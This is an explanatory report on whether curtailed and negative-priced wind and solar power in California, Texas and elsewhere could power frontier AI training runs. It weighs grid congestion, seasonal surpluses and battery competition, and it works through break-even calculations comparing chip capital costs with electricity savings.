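# Curtailed and Negative-Priced Electricity as an Input to Frontier Model Training

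## Surplus electricity and what a training run needs

Power grids with a lot of wind and solar sometimes produce more electricity than their customers use or their lines can carry. Wind and solar plants then produce less than the weather would allow, which is called curtailment, or the wholesale price falls below zero and generators pay to keep producing. The term "surplus power" covers both. Meanwhile, AI companies have started to build data centres that draw as much power as a city, and they have had trouble getting grid connections for them. Whether surplus power could train the largest AI models depends on how power markets set negative prices, who pays those prices, and how a training run draws its power.

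### A sunny midday in the wholesale market

In many wholesale electricity markets, the grid operator runs an auction. Generators offer power at a price, and the operator accepts offers from the cheapest upwards until supply covers demand. The last offer accepted sets the price for all of them. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, holds a day-ahead auction, then adjusts the result in fifteen-minute and five-minute markets as actual demand becomes clear.

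CAISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) shows the supply offers and demand in its market at 16:45 on 1 September 2025. Offers at or below zero came largely from renewable plants. Offers between zero and $100 per megawatt-hour (MWh) came mostly from gas, coal and storage, and those above $100 came mainly from storage and hydro. Demand, which hardly changes with price, met supply at about $63 per MWh, where the marginal seller was probably a battery.

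On a mild, sunny day in April, few people run heaters or air conditioners. Solar output climbs through the morning, and by midday cheap offers have pushed gas plants out of the accepted part of the same stack. Some gas plants stay on anyway. According to *Solar and wind power curtailments are increasing in California* (2025), from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, reliability rules require a certain amount of gas generation, and the plants have to be running in time for the evening, when demand rises and the sun sets. Batteries absorb part of the excess around noon. If supply still exceeds demand at a price of zero, the operator starts to turn plants down, beginning with those that made the highest offers. If the last solar farm it needs has offered at minus $15, that is the price for the whole system.

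Prices also differ by place. CAISO calculates a nodal price at each point where power enters or leaves the network: the cost of serving one more unit of demand there, given the limits of the lines. It has three main parts:

nodal price = energy + congestion + losses

The energy part of the price is the same across the region. The congestion part appears when a line is full, because the operator must then run more expensive plants on one side of it while holding back cheaper ones on the other. Suppose the energy part is minus $5 per MWh and a solar farm sits behind a full line that takes off another $25. Ignoring losses, the price at the farm is minus $30. If the congestion part is plus $40 on the other side of the line, the price there is $35 in the same five minutes. Real gaps can be much wider. In *Curtail to Compute*, a study of siting data centres near stranded Californian solar power,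 Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found differences of more than $200 per MWh between places less than 200 miles apart.

### Two causes of curtailment

The energy and congestion parts of the price correspond to the two causes of curtailment that the EIA gives. Oversupply occurs when total generation exceeds demand, and congestion occurs when the lines cannot carry the available power. A data centre almost anywhere on the grid could use surplus power from oversupply, but power stuck behind a full line can be used only by a customer on the same side of it. Yu and colleagues attribute over 70% of California's curtailment to local congestion, so most of the state's curtailed power is tied to particular places, many of them inland and far from the coastal cities.

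Grid operators rarely order curtailment directly. In the western market that CAISO runs, it found that 89% of curtailment in 2025 happened because the price fell below the minimum at which plants had offered to produce. Another 9% came from plants that had scheduled their output without naming a price. Curtailment and negative prices therefore often occur together, with some wind and solar farms stopping production while others nearby pay to keep running.

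### Why anyone pays to produce

Solar and wind farms have no fuel costs, so without subsidies their owners would be expected to stop selling when the price falls to zero. Subsidies can make it profitable to sell at negative prices. In the United States, a production tax credit pays eligible plants for each unit they sell, and the EIA's *Negative wholesale electricity prices occur in RTOs* (2012) put it at $22 per MWh at the time. With that credit, a wind farm selling at minus $20 per MWh still makes $2, but at minus $25 it loses $3 and does better to stop. According to Grid Status' *Batteries Boom but Solar Slides in CAISO* (2026), congestion leads to curtailment in the Californian spring because prices at the affected nodes fall too far for the credit to cover the loss.

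But a negative offer does not always produce a negative price. Knowledge Problem's *Market Design and Negative Prices* points out that subsidised wind farms may offer below zero to make sure they are scheduled. When demand is high enough, the last offer accepted still comes from a more expensive plant, and the wind farm receives that positive price.

Contracts have a similar effect to subsidies. Many plants sell under long-term contracts that pay a fixed price for each MWh delivered, regardless of the wholesale price. Modo Energy (2026) found that payments outside the market keep Californian solar plants exporting when the wholesale price alone would lead them to stop. In April 2026 these plants' capture rate, which compares what solar earns in the wholesale market with the average price there, was minus 38%.

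Other plants keep running because stopping is expensive or difficult. Shutting down and restarting a large steam turbine uses fuel and wears out parts. Nuclear operators try to stay at full power, and hydro operators may have to keep water flowing to protect fish. The EIA says generators will often pay to run for five minutes or an hour, but rarely for a whole day, so periods of negative prices tend to be brief.

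*Affordability and competitiveness take centre stage*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), describes negative prices as a sign that a power system lacks flexibility, for technical, regulatory or contractual reasons. Adding flexibility therefore shrinks the surplus. Negative prices became less frequent in California in 2025, and the IEA links the decline largely to new batteries. A data centre that relies on cheap midday power has to compete with those batteries for it.

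### What a data centre pays

Many electricity customers do not pay the hourly wholesale price, so a data centre does not necessarily earn $20 for every MWh it uses when that price is minus $20. Ma (2026), in *Negative prices for electricity are getting more common in Europe*, makes this point about households, whose rates suppliers often set in advance. It also applies to a company on a fixed-price supply contract. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, the conventional data centre in Silicon Valley buys all its power at standard commercial rates, however low the price falls a few hours' drive inland.

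Even a customer who pays the hourly wholesale price also pays for delivery through the grid, and usually taxes and levies. For example, a data centre with network charges of $25 per MWh and taxes of $10 per MWh (both figures are illustrative) would still pay $15 per MWh when the wholesale price is minus $20.

Charges for peak demand are a bigger obstacle to running only in cheap hours. Utilities commonly bill large customers for the highest power they draw, however briefly they draw it. At $10 per kilowatt per month, again an invented but ordinary figure, each megawatt costs $120,000 a year. A data centre that runs all year spreads this over 8,760 hours and pays about $14 per MWh. One that runs only when California's day-ahead price is negative, which CAISO puts at 7.1% of intervals in 2025, spreads the same charge over about 620 hours and pays about $193 per MWh. A developer can avoid part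 of this charge by building next to a solar farm and connecting to it directly, but the computers' running hours then depend on the farm's output.

The possible saving is also modest. Wholesale electricity in CAISO's area cost an average of about $42 per MWh in 2025, so a data centre that got its energy free would save roughly that much, plus any payment for taking power at a negative price.

### How a training run uses power

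During training, a program adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its output. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that training a recent frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes around 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP). To finish in a reasonable time, companies divide the work among as many as hundreds of thousands of accelerators, chips built for AI, such as GPUs.

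These chips each take a share of the data and calculate how the parameters should change. They then combine their results, update the model and start the next step together, repeating this for weeks or months. In the standard method, if one chip drops out, all the others have to wait. Power use dips briefly while the chips exchange results, but averaged over minutes it stays nearly constant, day and night. Operators can pause a run and resume it from a checkpoint, a regularly saved copy of the model and its training state. Unless they pause it, a training cluster behaves as a firm load, which the grid must be able to supply in full at every hour.

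Inference means using the finished model to answer people's requests. Demand varies with the time of day for users, and a company can serve requests from many sites because they are largely independent of one another. Changes in training methods have blurred the line between training and inference. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text and other data from a vast collection. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Producing the attempts is itself inference, so this part needs less tight coordination between chips than pre-training does.

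### How much power, and how fast it grows

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, studied the power demand of single training runs together with EPRI, a research organisation for the electricity industry. The largest runs had passed 100 megawatts (MW), and the figure had been growing 2.2-fold a year. The forecast rests on a simple relation:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in energy efficiency × growth in run length)

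Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and Epoch AI expects reinforcement learning to help keep it growing. The energy efficiency of leading chips has improved by 40% a year, and runs have lengthened by 26% to 50% a year. Using middle values, the power needed for the largest runs grows by a factor of 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.4), or about 2.3, each year, which is close to the observed growth. But many runs already last more than 100 days, and developers in a fast-moving field lose ground while a model is still training. Epoch AI therefore expects run lengths to grow by only 10% to 20% a year. If they grow by 15% instead of 40%, power demand grows about 2.8-fold a year. The full forecast is for power demand to grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, with the largest run needing 4 to 16 gigawatts (GW) in 2030. The pressure to finish runs quickly also counts against using surplus power, because waiting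 for cheap electricity makes a run longer.

There is little newer evidence on the power draw of single runs. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* charts the estimates in Epoch AI's database of models. In August 2026 the largest was still just over 100 MW, about twenty times the figure for GPT-3 in 2020. The apparent stall in growth is probably due to missing recent runs, since the chart can include only models with estimates and data centres have kept growing. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

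OpenAI's disclosures allow a rough check. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the company's whole computing fleet at 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW a year later, with use in 2025 split about evenly between inference and research and development. Ostrovsky presents estimates that final training runs have taken less than a quarter of OpenAI's research and development compute. If those shares applied to the fleet at the end of 2025, final runs would average less than 240 MW, though a run lasting only a few months could draw more while under way. A few hundred megawatts is a fair guess for the largest runs of late 2026. Writing in July 2026, Ostrovsky still expected runs of 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends hold, more than the roughly 7 GW capacity of the largest US power plant.

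### Hours against months

A 100-day training run needs 2,400 consecutive hours of power. Surplus power comes in windows of a few hours, in California mostly around midday and most often in spring. A cluster that computed only during the state's negative-priced hours, of which the day-ahead market had about 620 in 2025, would need nearly four years to do the same work. Even in the first quarter of 2026, when Spain had a record 397 negative-priced hours according to Euronews (2026), prices there were not negative for more than four-fifths of the time.

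Availability, the share of hours in a year in which surplus power can be had, is higher in some locations. Yu and colleagues estimated it at 54% in simulations of a site in Fresno County. At that rate the run would take about six months, with constant stopping and starting. A developer could also make up the time by installing more accelerators. Finishing in 100 days at an availability of 7.1% would take about fourteen times as many accelerators and fourteen times the installed power, the most that the site can draw. The accelerators would stand idle for the other 93% of the time, and they cost far more than the electricity they use.

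## How much surplus power there is, when and where

California's grid operator (CAISO) curtailed 3.4 terawatt-hours (TWh, a million MWh each) of wind and solar power in 2024, 29% more than in 2023, according to Yu and colleagues. Monthly figures in CAISO's *Key Statistics* add up to 3.77 TWh for 2025 (January 2026 edition) and 5.12 TWh for the first nine months of 2026 (October 2026 edition), 48% more than in the same months of 2025.

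The 2024 total averages about 390 MW over the year. A 1 GW data centre campus at full load uses 8.8 TWh a year, and the 5.4 TWh that California curtailed in the twelve months to September 2026 would cover only about 62% of that. A 100-day training run at 300 MW, a fair guess for the power draw of the largest runs of late 2026, would use 0.72 TWh, half of what California curtailed in April 2026. So the state has enough surplus energy for several frontier runs a year, but it is hard to use because most of it comes in a few months, for a few hours a day, at scattered points on the grid.

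Other grids count different things, so the table below allows only rough comparisons. The Californian percentages are for the day-ahead market.

| Grid | Period | Energy curtailed | Average power | Negative-priced hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2024 | 3.4 TWh | 390 MW | 8.8% of the year |
| California | 2025 | 3.77 TWh | 430 MW | 7.1% of the year |
| California | Jan–Sep 2026 | 5.12 TWh | 780 MW | – |
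| Texas | 2023 | 5 to 19 TWh (explained below) | 0.6 to 2.2 GW | – |
| Eastern and southern Australia | 2025 | over 7 TWh | 800 MW | – |
| Germany | 2025 | – | – | 573 hours, 6.5% of the year |
| Spain | Jan–Mar 2026 | – | – | 397 hours, 18% of the quarter |

Australia's National Electricity Market (NEM) curtailed more than 7 TWh of utility-scale solar and wind generation in 2025, according to Rystad Energy research reported in PV Tech's *Utility-scale solar and wind curtailment exceeds 7TWh in NEM in 2025*. Solar plants accounted for 52% of the curtailed energy. In South Australia, the worst-affected state, large solar plants lost 38% of their potential output.

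Germany has one wholesale price for the whole country, so a data centre anywhere in it could in principle buy at the negative price in those 573 hours. But a single price does not reflect local surpluses. When a full transmission line forces a wind farm on the north coast to cut its output, a buyer next door still pays the national price, which may be well above zero. Great Britain also has a single national price, so buyers near Scottish wind farms face the same problem. In California and Texas, each node has its own price, so a local surplus lowers the price for nearby buyers who pay the nodal price.

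In California, curtailment rose by 11% in 2025, while negative prices became less frequent. CAISO counts negative prices across the territories of the large utilities, averaging over thousands of customers, whereas curtailment happens at individual plants. If new batteries made negative prices less frequent, as the IEA suggests, they probably reduced the statewide surplus while full transmission lines kept more solar power from being delivered. In that case, the regional price has become a worse guide to where surplus power is.

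### Spring middays

Curtailment in California varies greatly by season. Averaged over day and night, it was about 2,000 MW in April 2026 but only 210 MW in August. April and May together accounted for 57% of the energy curtailed in the first nine months of 2026. From November 2025 to January 2026, curtailment averaged 39 MW statewide, too little to run even a small AI data centre. CAISO found that negative prices were also rare late in 2025, making up only 1.3% of fifteen-minute prices in November and 2.2% in December.

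On a spring day, most of the surplus falls between about 9 am and 4 pm, according to Yu and colleagues, and solar curtailment is often 10 to 20 times wind curtailment. If all of April 2026's curtailment had fallen in those seven hours each day, it would have averaged about 7 GW. Reported peaks are similar. Energy GPS's *Coping with Curtailment* (2026) describes solar curtailment of up to 8 GW on several days in mid-May and close to 10 GW on Saturday 30 May. The midday surplus in spring is therefore more than enough to power any training cluster now in operation, if the cluster had access to it.

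Even in season, the surplus varies from day to day. Grid Status reported that solar plants set an output record on 11 May 2026 with little curtailment. They had produced far less the day before, because congestion in much of the region drove prices down and plants cut back. To plan a day of computing, a cluster operator would therefore need to forecast which transmission lines will be congested as well as how sunny it will be.

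New wind power has done little so far to extend the surplus into the night. SunZia, a wind project in New Mexico with a planned capacity of 3.5 GW, started sending power to California in the spring of 2026. Grid Status found that wind curtailment, like solar curtailment, peaks in the afternoon, when solar output is high and the rest of the system needs the least power.

In one unusual case, the daily average price at a generating unit at The Geysers, a geothermal complex north of San Francisco, was below zero for most of April 2026 and fell as low as minus $60 per MWh. Geothermal plants run day and night, so a data centre next to that unit could have had weeks of very cheap power with few interruptions. But congestion on the transmission lines caused the low prices, so they could disappear once repairs or upgrades relieve it.

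### Plant by plant in Texas

Statewide totals add up many small and separate surpluses. Maji, Irwin and colleagues, in *A First Look at Node-Level Curtailment of Renewable Energy and its Implications*, took them apart for Texas. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, publishes data for each plant after a delay of 60 days. For every quarter of an hour in 2023, the researchers compared what each plant could have produced with what ERCOT scheduled it to produce:

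curtailed energy = (possible output − scheduled output) × duration

They did this for 281 nodes, 112 of them solar and 169 wind, where a node is one or more plants at the same location. A fifth of the nodes accounted for 77% of the curtailed energy but only 23% of the wind and solar capacity. More than half of the curtailed energy was in the west of the state, the most thinly populated part, and 0.5% was in the Houston area, the most densely populated.

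At 70% of nodes, curtailment occurred in less than 10% of the hours in the year. It occurred in at least 10% of hours at 43% of wind nodes, but at only 10% of solar nodes. The median spell of curtailment lasted 15 minutes, the shortest the data can show, and 90% of spells lasted less than two hours at solar nodes and less than one hour at wind nodes. The longest solar spell lasted 16 hours and the longest wind spell more than a week.

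The median makes the surplus look more broken up than it is, because most of these spells involved hardly any energy. In the median wind interval with curtailment, the plant lost just 2% of its possible output, too little to give a data centre a reason to start up. But ERCOT curtailed more than 99% of a plant's output in a quarter of the solar intervals and a tenth of the wind ones. A data centre operator would find it more useful to know how long the large surpluses last. Maji and colleagues note that many spells lasted several hours, although these were a small share of the total.

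The small amount of curtailed energy at each node is a bigger problem for frontier training. Among the fifth of nodes with the most curtailment, the median daily amount on days with any curtailment was 25.5 MWh. Spread over 24 hours, that is about 1 MW, enough to power only a small server room. The largest amount at any node in one day was 9.7 GWh, an average of about 400 MW, so a few nodes could occasionally have powered a large training run.

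The statewide total for Texas could be about 19 TWh or about 4.9 TWh a year, because the paper is inconsistent about a unit. It gives average curtailment across the grid as 555.2 MWh per 15 minutes, which yields the higher total. But it also says this average exceeds the capacity of all but one wind node, and the largest node has a capacity of 669.5 MW. That comparison holds only if the average is 555 MW, which yields the lower total. The findings about shares and durations are the same with either unit.

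Curtailed power in Texas was often not free. The median nodal price was $15 per MWh during curtailment, compared with $21 at other times. Small curtailments raised that median; in intervals when a node lost at least 5 MWh, it was minus $1.50. At the 30% of nodes with frequent curtailment, price was a fairly good signal of whether ERCOT was holding back output, but a poor guide to how much. A price below minus $15 at those nodes meant a better than 70% chance of curtailment.

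These results make the 54% availability that Yu and colleagues used for Fresno County look high. The sun is up for only about half the hours in a year, most Californian curtailment is solar, and very little of it happens in winter. However, their simulated data centre draws only 20 MW, so it can run on surpluses too small for a 300 MW cluster. Availability falls as the load grows, which makes an estimate for 20 MW a poor guide to availability for a training campus.

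### Behind a full line

Most surplus power in both states is local. CAISO's daily reports support Yu and colleagues' figure of over 70% for California. In the first five months of 2025, CAISO classed about 80% of curtailed power as local (2.19 of 2.74 TWh). This is because developers built solar farms in the Central Valley and the southern deserts, where land is cheap and sunshine is plentiful, and on sunny days the lines to the coastal cities fill up before customers there have all the power they could use.

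The best-known bottleneck is Path 15, a transmission corridor through the Central Valley that links the northern and southern halves of California's grid. CAISO's transmission plan, which Yu and colleagues analysed, projects congestion on it for 7,343 hours a year by 2039, or 84% of the time. A site in the valley would not necessarily have surplus power for that long, because the line can also be full at night or in winter.

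Using a price-based test, Maji and colleagues found an even larger local share in Texas. ERCOT divides its grid into five areas, called hubs, and publishes an average price for each. Without congestion, every node in a hub has the same price. If a node's price equalled the hub average during curtailment, the researchers attributed the curtailment to oversupply. If the two differed, they attributed it to congestion. By this test, congestion caused 74% of the curtailment events and 93% of the curtailed energy. The test probably overstates congestion somewhat, because one full line in a corner of a hub shifts the hub average away from the prices at nodes far from that line, and curtailment at those nodes then also counts as congestion.

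The choice of site is very important. When full transmission lines force wind and solar farms in southern Texas to cut their output, a data centre beside them can use the spare power, while one in the north of the state would probably run on gas.

A load at the right node also has a size limit. In an invented example, solar farms behind a full line are holding back 300 MW, and the price there is minus $20 per MWh. A data centre drawing 200 MW lets the farms produce 200 MW more. They still hold back 100 MW, so the line stays full and the price stays at minus $20. Before grid charges, the data centre earns $4,000 an hour.

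Now suppose the data centre draws 500 MW. The farms run at full output, which supplies the 300 MW that had been surplus, and the other 200 MW comes from power that used to leave over the line. The line is no longer full, so the congestion part of the price disappears and the node returns to the regional price, say $35/MWh. The data centre pays that price for all 500 MW, or $17,500 an hour. A large buyer can therefore eliminate its own discount. It does best by keeping its draw slightly below the surplus, which requires a load that is flexible or much smaller than the usual surplus.

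A 1 GW campus would use more than the full output of any single solar or wind node in the Texas data. The largest solar node could produce 457 MW and the largest wind node 670 MW. Several plants may sit behind the same full transmission line, and a buyer there can draw on all of their surpluses. A developer looking for a gigawatt of surplus therefore needs a whole congested district.

### When the neighbours have it too

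Within Texas, surpluses at different nodes often come at different times. Maji and colleagues scored how closely pairs of nodes matched in when curtailment occurred, with 1 being a perfect match. Among nodes less than 50 miles apart, only 9.9% of solar pairs and 0.5% of wind pairs scored above 0.6. When the score also took into account the amount curtailed, the shares rose to 29% and 6%, which suggests that large surpluses coincide more often than small ones. In nearly a third of the pairs of one solar and one wind node, curtailment at one was slightly more likely when there was none at the other. A data centre with access to both kinds of node would get longer periods of surplus power than it would from either alone.

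Prices can also diverge between larger regions. In June 2026, strong wind pushed West Texas's average real-time price to its lowest June level in three years, while the other Texas hubs reached three-year highs, according to Energy GPS's *A Tale of Two Halves* (2026).

Solar output peaks at nearly the same time in California, Arizona and Nevada, because the sun is overhead at nearly the same time. For some years California sold part of its midday surplus to its neighbours, but they have since built their own solar farms. Grid Status found that midday solar output at three utilities in Arizona and New Mexico was 640 MW higher in April 2026 than a year earlier. California imported power at midday that month, after exporting it in the previous three Aprils.

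CAISO's quarterly estimates of the curtailment avoided through real-time trade in the west confirm the change. In the second quarter of 2025, California curtailed 1.44 million MWh, and trade avoided about 113,000 MWh more. A year later, curtailment had risen to 3.51 million MWh, but the neighbours took less surplus power, and trade avoided only 81,000 MWh.

Two solar-powered sites in the same part of the country would mostly have surplus power at the same times. A company that hopes to move its computing between sites to follow cheap power would benefit more from pairing a solar site with a wind site, or from choosing sites far enough apart to have different weather and daylight hours.

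### How long the surplus will last

A data centre takes years to pay for itself, so its owner has to consider how much surplus power there will be in 2030 as well as how much there was last April. Batteries, transmission lines and new demand could all shrink the surplus.

Batteries have had the clearest effect on the surplus so far. Across the western market, their charging reached nearly 10% of midday load in 2025. Grid Status credits batteries and exports with holding April curtailment in California roughly steady from 2023 to 2025. But in May 2026, curtailment was 221% higher than a year earlier, even though battery capacity had grown by 33%, according to S&P Global (2026). The surplus had spread well beyond a few nodes, with prices in southern California averaging $2.80 per MWh that month during on-peak (daytime and evening) hours, 81% less than in May 2025.

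On an average day in April 2026, California curtailed about 49 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity. Modo Energy's *CAISO BESS Buildout* (2026) puts the energy capacity of the state's grid batteries at 64 GWh at the end of June. If those batteries were already filling up at midday, absorbing the curtailed electricity would take about three-quarters as much storage again, located on the same side of congested transmission lines as the surplus and emptied every night. Developers added 4.2 GWh in the first half of 2026, the slowest half-year for new battery power capacity since 2023. At that rate, adding enough storage would take almost six years, even if nobody built another solar farm. S&P Global quotes an expectation of about 3 GW of new solar in 2026 alone.

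Batteries are also unlikely to absorb the last part of the surplus, so some curtailment will probably remain. Yu and colleagues point out that a battery that fills up only on the sunniest days of April and May earns nothing for most of the year. Few investors would build one. The same reasoning applies to a data centre, whose chips cost far more than batteries.

New transmission lines relieve congestion, but they are slow and expensive to build. CAISO estimates that the lines needed to serve the San Francisco Bay Area would cost between $700 million and $1.1 billion. SunZia, a wind project with a 552-mile line across New Mexico and into Arizona, took 20 years to develop. A new line can also bring in more power than the grid beyond it can carry. California buyers have contracted for 3.1 GW of SunZia's wind power, but in the spring of 2026 CAISO had rights to carry only about 2.1 GW on the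 final stretch.

New demand has so far absorbed little of the surplus. CAISO served 239.2 TWh in 2025, slightly less than the 241.8 TWh it served in 2024. Some projects aim to use surplus power directly. Utility Dive describes a company that planned to make three tonnes of hydrogen a day from solar power. At a typical 55 kWh per kilogram, that would take about 165 MWh a day, or a third of one percent of average daily curtailment in April 2026.

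Ordinary data centres would take much more. One that draws a constant 1 GW uses 7 GWh between 9 am and 4 pm, and seven of them in the right places would use up an average April day's surplus without varying their demand. A developer who builds a cluster for cheap midday hours risks losing that power to any neighbour with a firm load, who can use it too and is willing to pay more.

Part of the 48% rise in 2026 may also reverse, so extrapolating it would be a mistake. Among the possible causes Grid Status lists, solar growth in neighbouring states will probably last, but line outages are temporary. The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant also ran both its reactors in April 2026, after one had been off for refuelling the previous spring, which added an average of 684 MW to supply. Utility Dive (2026), citing the EIA, reports that hydropower imports from the Pacific Northwest also increased after a drought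 there eased. Those imports depend on rain and snow.

Longer-term forecasts still show curtailment rising in the most congested places. CAISO projects that the Fresno area will have the highest curtailment rate in the state, reaching nearly 11% by 2039. The rate rises between 2034 and 2039 even with the planned lines and batteries, while the area's solar capacity is due to grow from 3.5 GW to 6.4 GW. These projections depend on what others build, and they cannot fully account for unannounced gigawatt-scale data centres, a few of which would change the result.

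Even if the forecast is right, the amount is modest for a frontier developer. If solar plants in the Central Valley produce about 28% of their capacity over the year, 6.4 GW of them could generate around 1,800 MW on average. The curtailed 11% would average about 200 MW, a fifth of what a 1 GW campus needs, and most of it would still arrive around midday in spring.

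## The cost of leaving chips idle

Accelerators that run only on surplus power lose value even while idle, because newer chips will outperform them within a few years no matter how little they are used. Comparing that loss with the savings on electricity shows how often surplus power must be available for this approach to save money.

### The break-even availability

Let K be the capital cost of an accelerator per hour of its life, including its share of the servers, network and building, and let e be the energy it uses in an hour of work. Let p be the normal price of power, q the price of surplus power and u the availability. An accelerator that runs only on surplus works for a fraction u of the time, so each useful hour has to pay for 1/u hours of ownership:

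cost per useful hour, running always = K + ep

cost per useful hour, running only on surplus = K/u + eq

Running only on surplus is therefore cheaper when

u > K / (K + e(p − q))

Suppose an accelerator costs $40,000, including its share of the surrounding infrastructure, and lasts four years, or 35,040 hours. The hardware then costs about $1.14 an hour. If the accelerator uses 1.4 kWh an hour with cooling, and power normally costs $50/MWh, electricity adds 7 cents an hour. Waiting for free surplus power would be worthwhile only if it were available at least 94% of the time. If the company earned $50 for every MWh it used, the threshold would still be 89%.

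When surplus power is free, the break-even availability is one minus electricity's share of the total cost. Electricity is 6% of the $1.21 hourly cost in this example, so the break-even availability is 94%. Whether waiting is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on electricity's share of the total cost in real data centres.

### Electricity's share of the cost

Epoch AI has modelled the yearly cost of a typical 1 GW data centre that a large US cloud company owns and fills with Nvidia's GB200 systems. The total comes to $8.5 million for each megawatt of computing equipment. The electricity part follows from four inputs: the hours in a year, the average share of capacity in use (71%), a factor of 1.14 for cooling and losses, and an industrial power price of 8.34 cents per kWh:

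8,760 × 0.71 × 1.14 × $83.40 ≈ $590,000 per megawatt per year

Electricity, at 8.34 cents per kWh, is about 7% of the site's total cost. The other $7.9 million, or about $1,115 for every MWh the site uses, pays for servers, buildings, staff and other expenses. Free surplus power would therefore have to be available 93% of the time to match the cost per unit of computing of buying power around the clock. This comparison favors surplus power, because the 8.34 cents is a full industrial rate, while the free power carries no delivery charges.

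The same figures give K and e for a single chip. A GPU in a GB200 system can draw 1.2 kW, but the rest of the server and the network need power too. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of power use, a facility at its peak draws 2.44 times as much as its GPUs alone. A megawatt of computing equipment holds about 480 of these GPUs, which puts K at about $1.89 and e at about 1.7 kWh in an average hour.

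The break-even availability depends little on how long the chips last. Epoch AI's yearly total for the 1 GW site rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven, but the break-even availability only drops from 95% to 92% between those two cases.

Other studies put electricity's share even lower. *Optimal Scheduling of Multi-Site AI Data Centers in Day-Ahead Markets* (Zhou and Cavraro, 2026) estimates that an hour of training on an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, uses about 3 cents of electricity, or 1.5% of the roughly $2 the chip rents for per hour. The estimate uses a wholesale price of $39/MWh and includes only the extra power a chip draws when it is busy, so Epoch AI's 7% is the better guide to a developer's full bill.

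### When a high price justifies a pause

The same quantities show when a company that normally runs all the time should stop. If the power price jumps to P, pausing for an hour saves eP and wastes K of chip time. The pause pays only when

P > K/e

For the illustrative accelerator, that means a price above about $810/MWh. Epoch AI's figures give $1,115.

The true threshold is roughly $1,200 rather than $810, because the company still has to buy power to do the paused work later, and because idle servers keep drawing electricity. Ji, Crozier and Liska (2026), in *Quantifying and Attributing Power Flexibility from GPU-Heavy Data Centers*, assume that a server with four GPUs draws 900 W when idle and 3,000 W at full load, so a pause saves only 70% of its power.

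Wholesale prices rarely get that high. In 2025, the day-ahead price in California's three largest data-centre markets peaked at $199/MWh, according to Zhou and Cavraro. A company with new chips would never have paused them that year if it had looked only at those prices.

Ji and colleagues tested how a data centre would respond to a price spike by simulating 400 GPUs with a queue of 150 jobs, each GPU earning $2.30 an hour. They raised the power price for one hour and let a scheduling program maximise profit. At $30/MWh, the program cooled the site in advance and moved small jobs into gaps in the schedule. It began to delay or reorder other work at about $600/MWh, and did so on a larger scale only above $3,000/MWh. A frontier training run should be harder to interrupt, because the simulated jobs lasted ten hours on average and could start late without holding up other work.

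Ji and colleagues suggest that companies training their own models might pause at lower electricity prices, since their profits do not depend directly on each job. But Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) argue in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* that a company that earns less than the market rent from an hour of its own computing should rent the chips to somebody else, so the rent is a minimum value for that hour. Their argument is stronger while chips are scarce, but it fails for an owner who cannot find a customer.

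Rents in late 2026 were well above the capital costs used so far. In mid-October, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Newkirk and colleagues' design allows about 1.3 kW per H100 with cooling, so its pause price is about $2,100/MWh. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 an hour for the newer B200 on 28 November. If a B200 uses as much power as a GPU in a GB200, its pause price is about $5,600/MWh.

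These rents may not last, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply of Nvidia servers. But even if the B200's rent fell by 80%, its pause price would still be about $1,100.

### Old chips and Bitcoin machines

Surplus power suits cheap hardware much better. If a company buys used accelerators for $3,500 each and expects four more years from them, K is only $0.10. With the same power use as before, the break-even availability falls to 59%, and pausing saves money whenever power costs more than $71/MWh.

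Chips have not become that cheap with age, though. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020, at $1.35 to $1.38 an hour in October 2026. At 1.4 kWh per hour of use, power would have to cost about $960/MWh before pausing the chip saved money. The cloud company CoreWeave has signed A100 contracts that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Even if an old chip is fully depreciated, its owner gives up nearly $1.35 for each hour it sits idle, as long as someone would rent it at that price.

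Turning the break-even formula round gives the most that a chip can cost if it is to run only on surplus:

K < e(p − q) × u / (1 − u)

If surplus power is free and available 54% of the time, the figure Yu and colleagues used for Fresno County, the limit is 8 cents an hour, or about $2,900 for an accelerator that lasts four years. The limit falls to less than $190 per accelerator if the power is available only 7.1% of the time, the share of 2025 in which California's day-ahead price was negative.

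Bitcoin mining already runs on hardware closer to these limits. A mining machine makes a vast number of guesses at a puzzle, and its owner earns bitcoin when one is right. A machine that costs $3,500, lasts four years and draws 3.5 kW (invented but typical figures) has a K of $0.10 and uses 17.5 cents of electricity an hour at $50/MWh. Electricity is almost two-thirds of its hourly cost, so waiting for free power is worthwhile if power is free only 36% of the time.

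| Hardware | K per hour | Energy per hour | Normal power price | Availability needed, free surplus | Availability needed, surplus at −$50/MWh | Pause price (K/e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New accelerator, illustration | $1.14 | 1.4 kWh | $50/MWh | 94% | 89% | $810/MWh |
| GB200, from Epoch AI's figures | $1.89 | 1.7 kWh | $83/MWh | 93% | 89% | $1,115/MWh |
| The same with a three-year life | $2.97 | 1.7 kWh | $83/MWh | 95% | 93% | $1,750/MWh |
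| The same with a seven-year life | $1.53 | 1.7 kWh | $83/MWh | 92% | 87% | $900/MWh |
| Used accelerator at $3,500 | $0.10 | 1.4 kWh | $50/MWh | 59% | 42% | $71/MWh |
| Bitcoin machine, illustration | $0.10 | 3.5 kWh | $50/MWh | 36% | 22% | $29/MWh |

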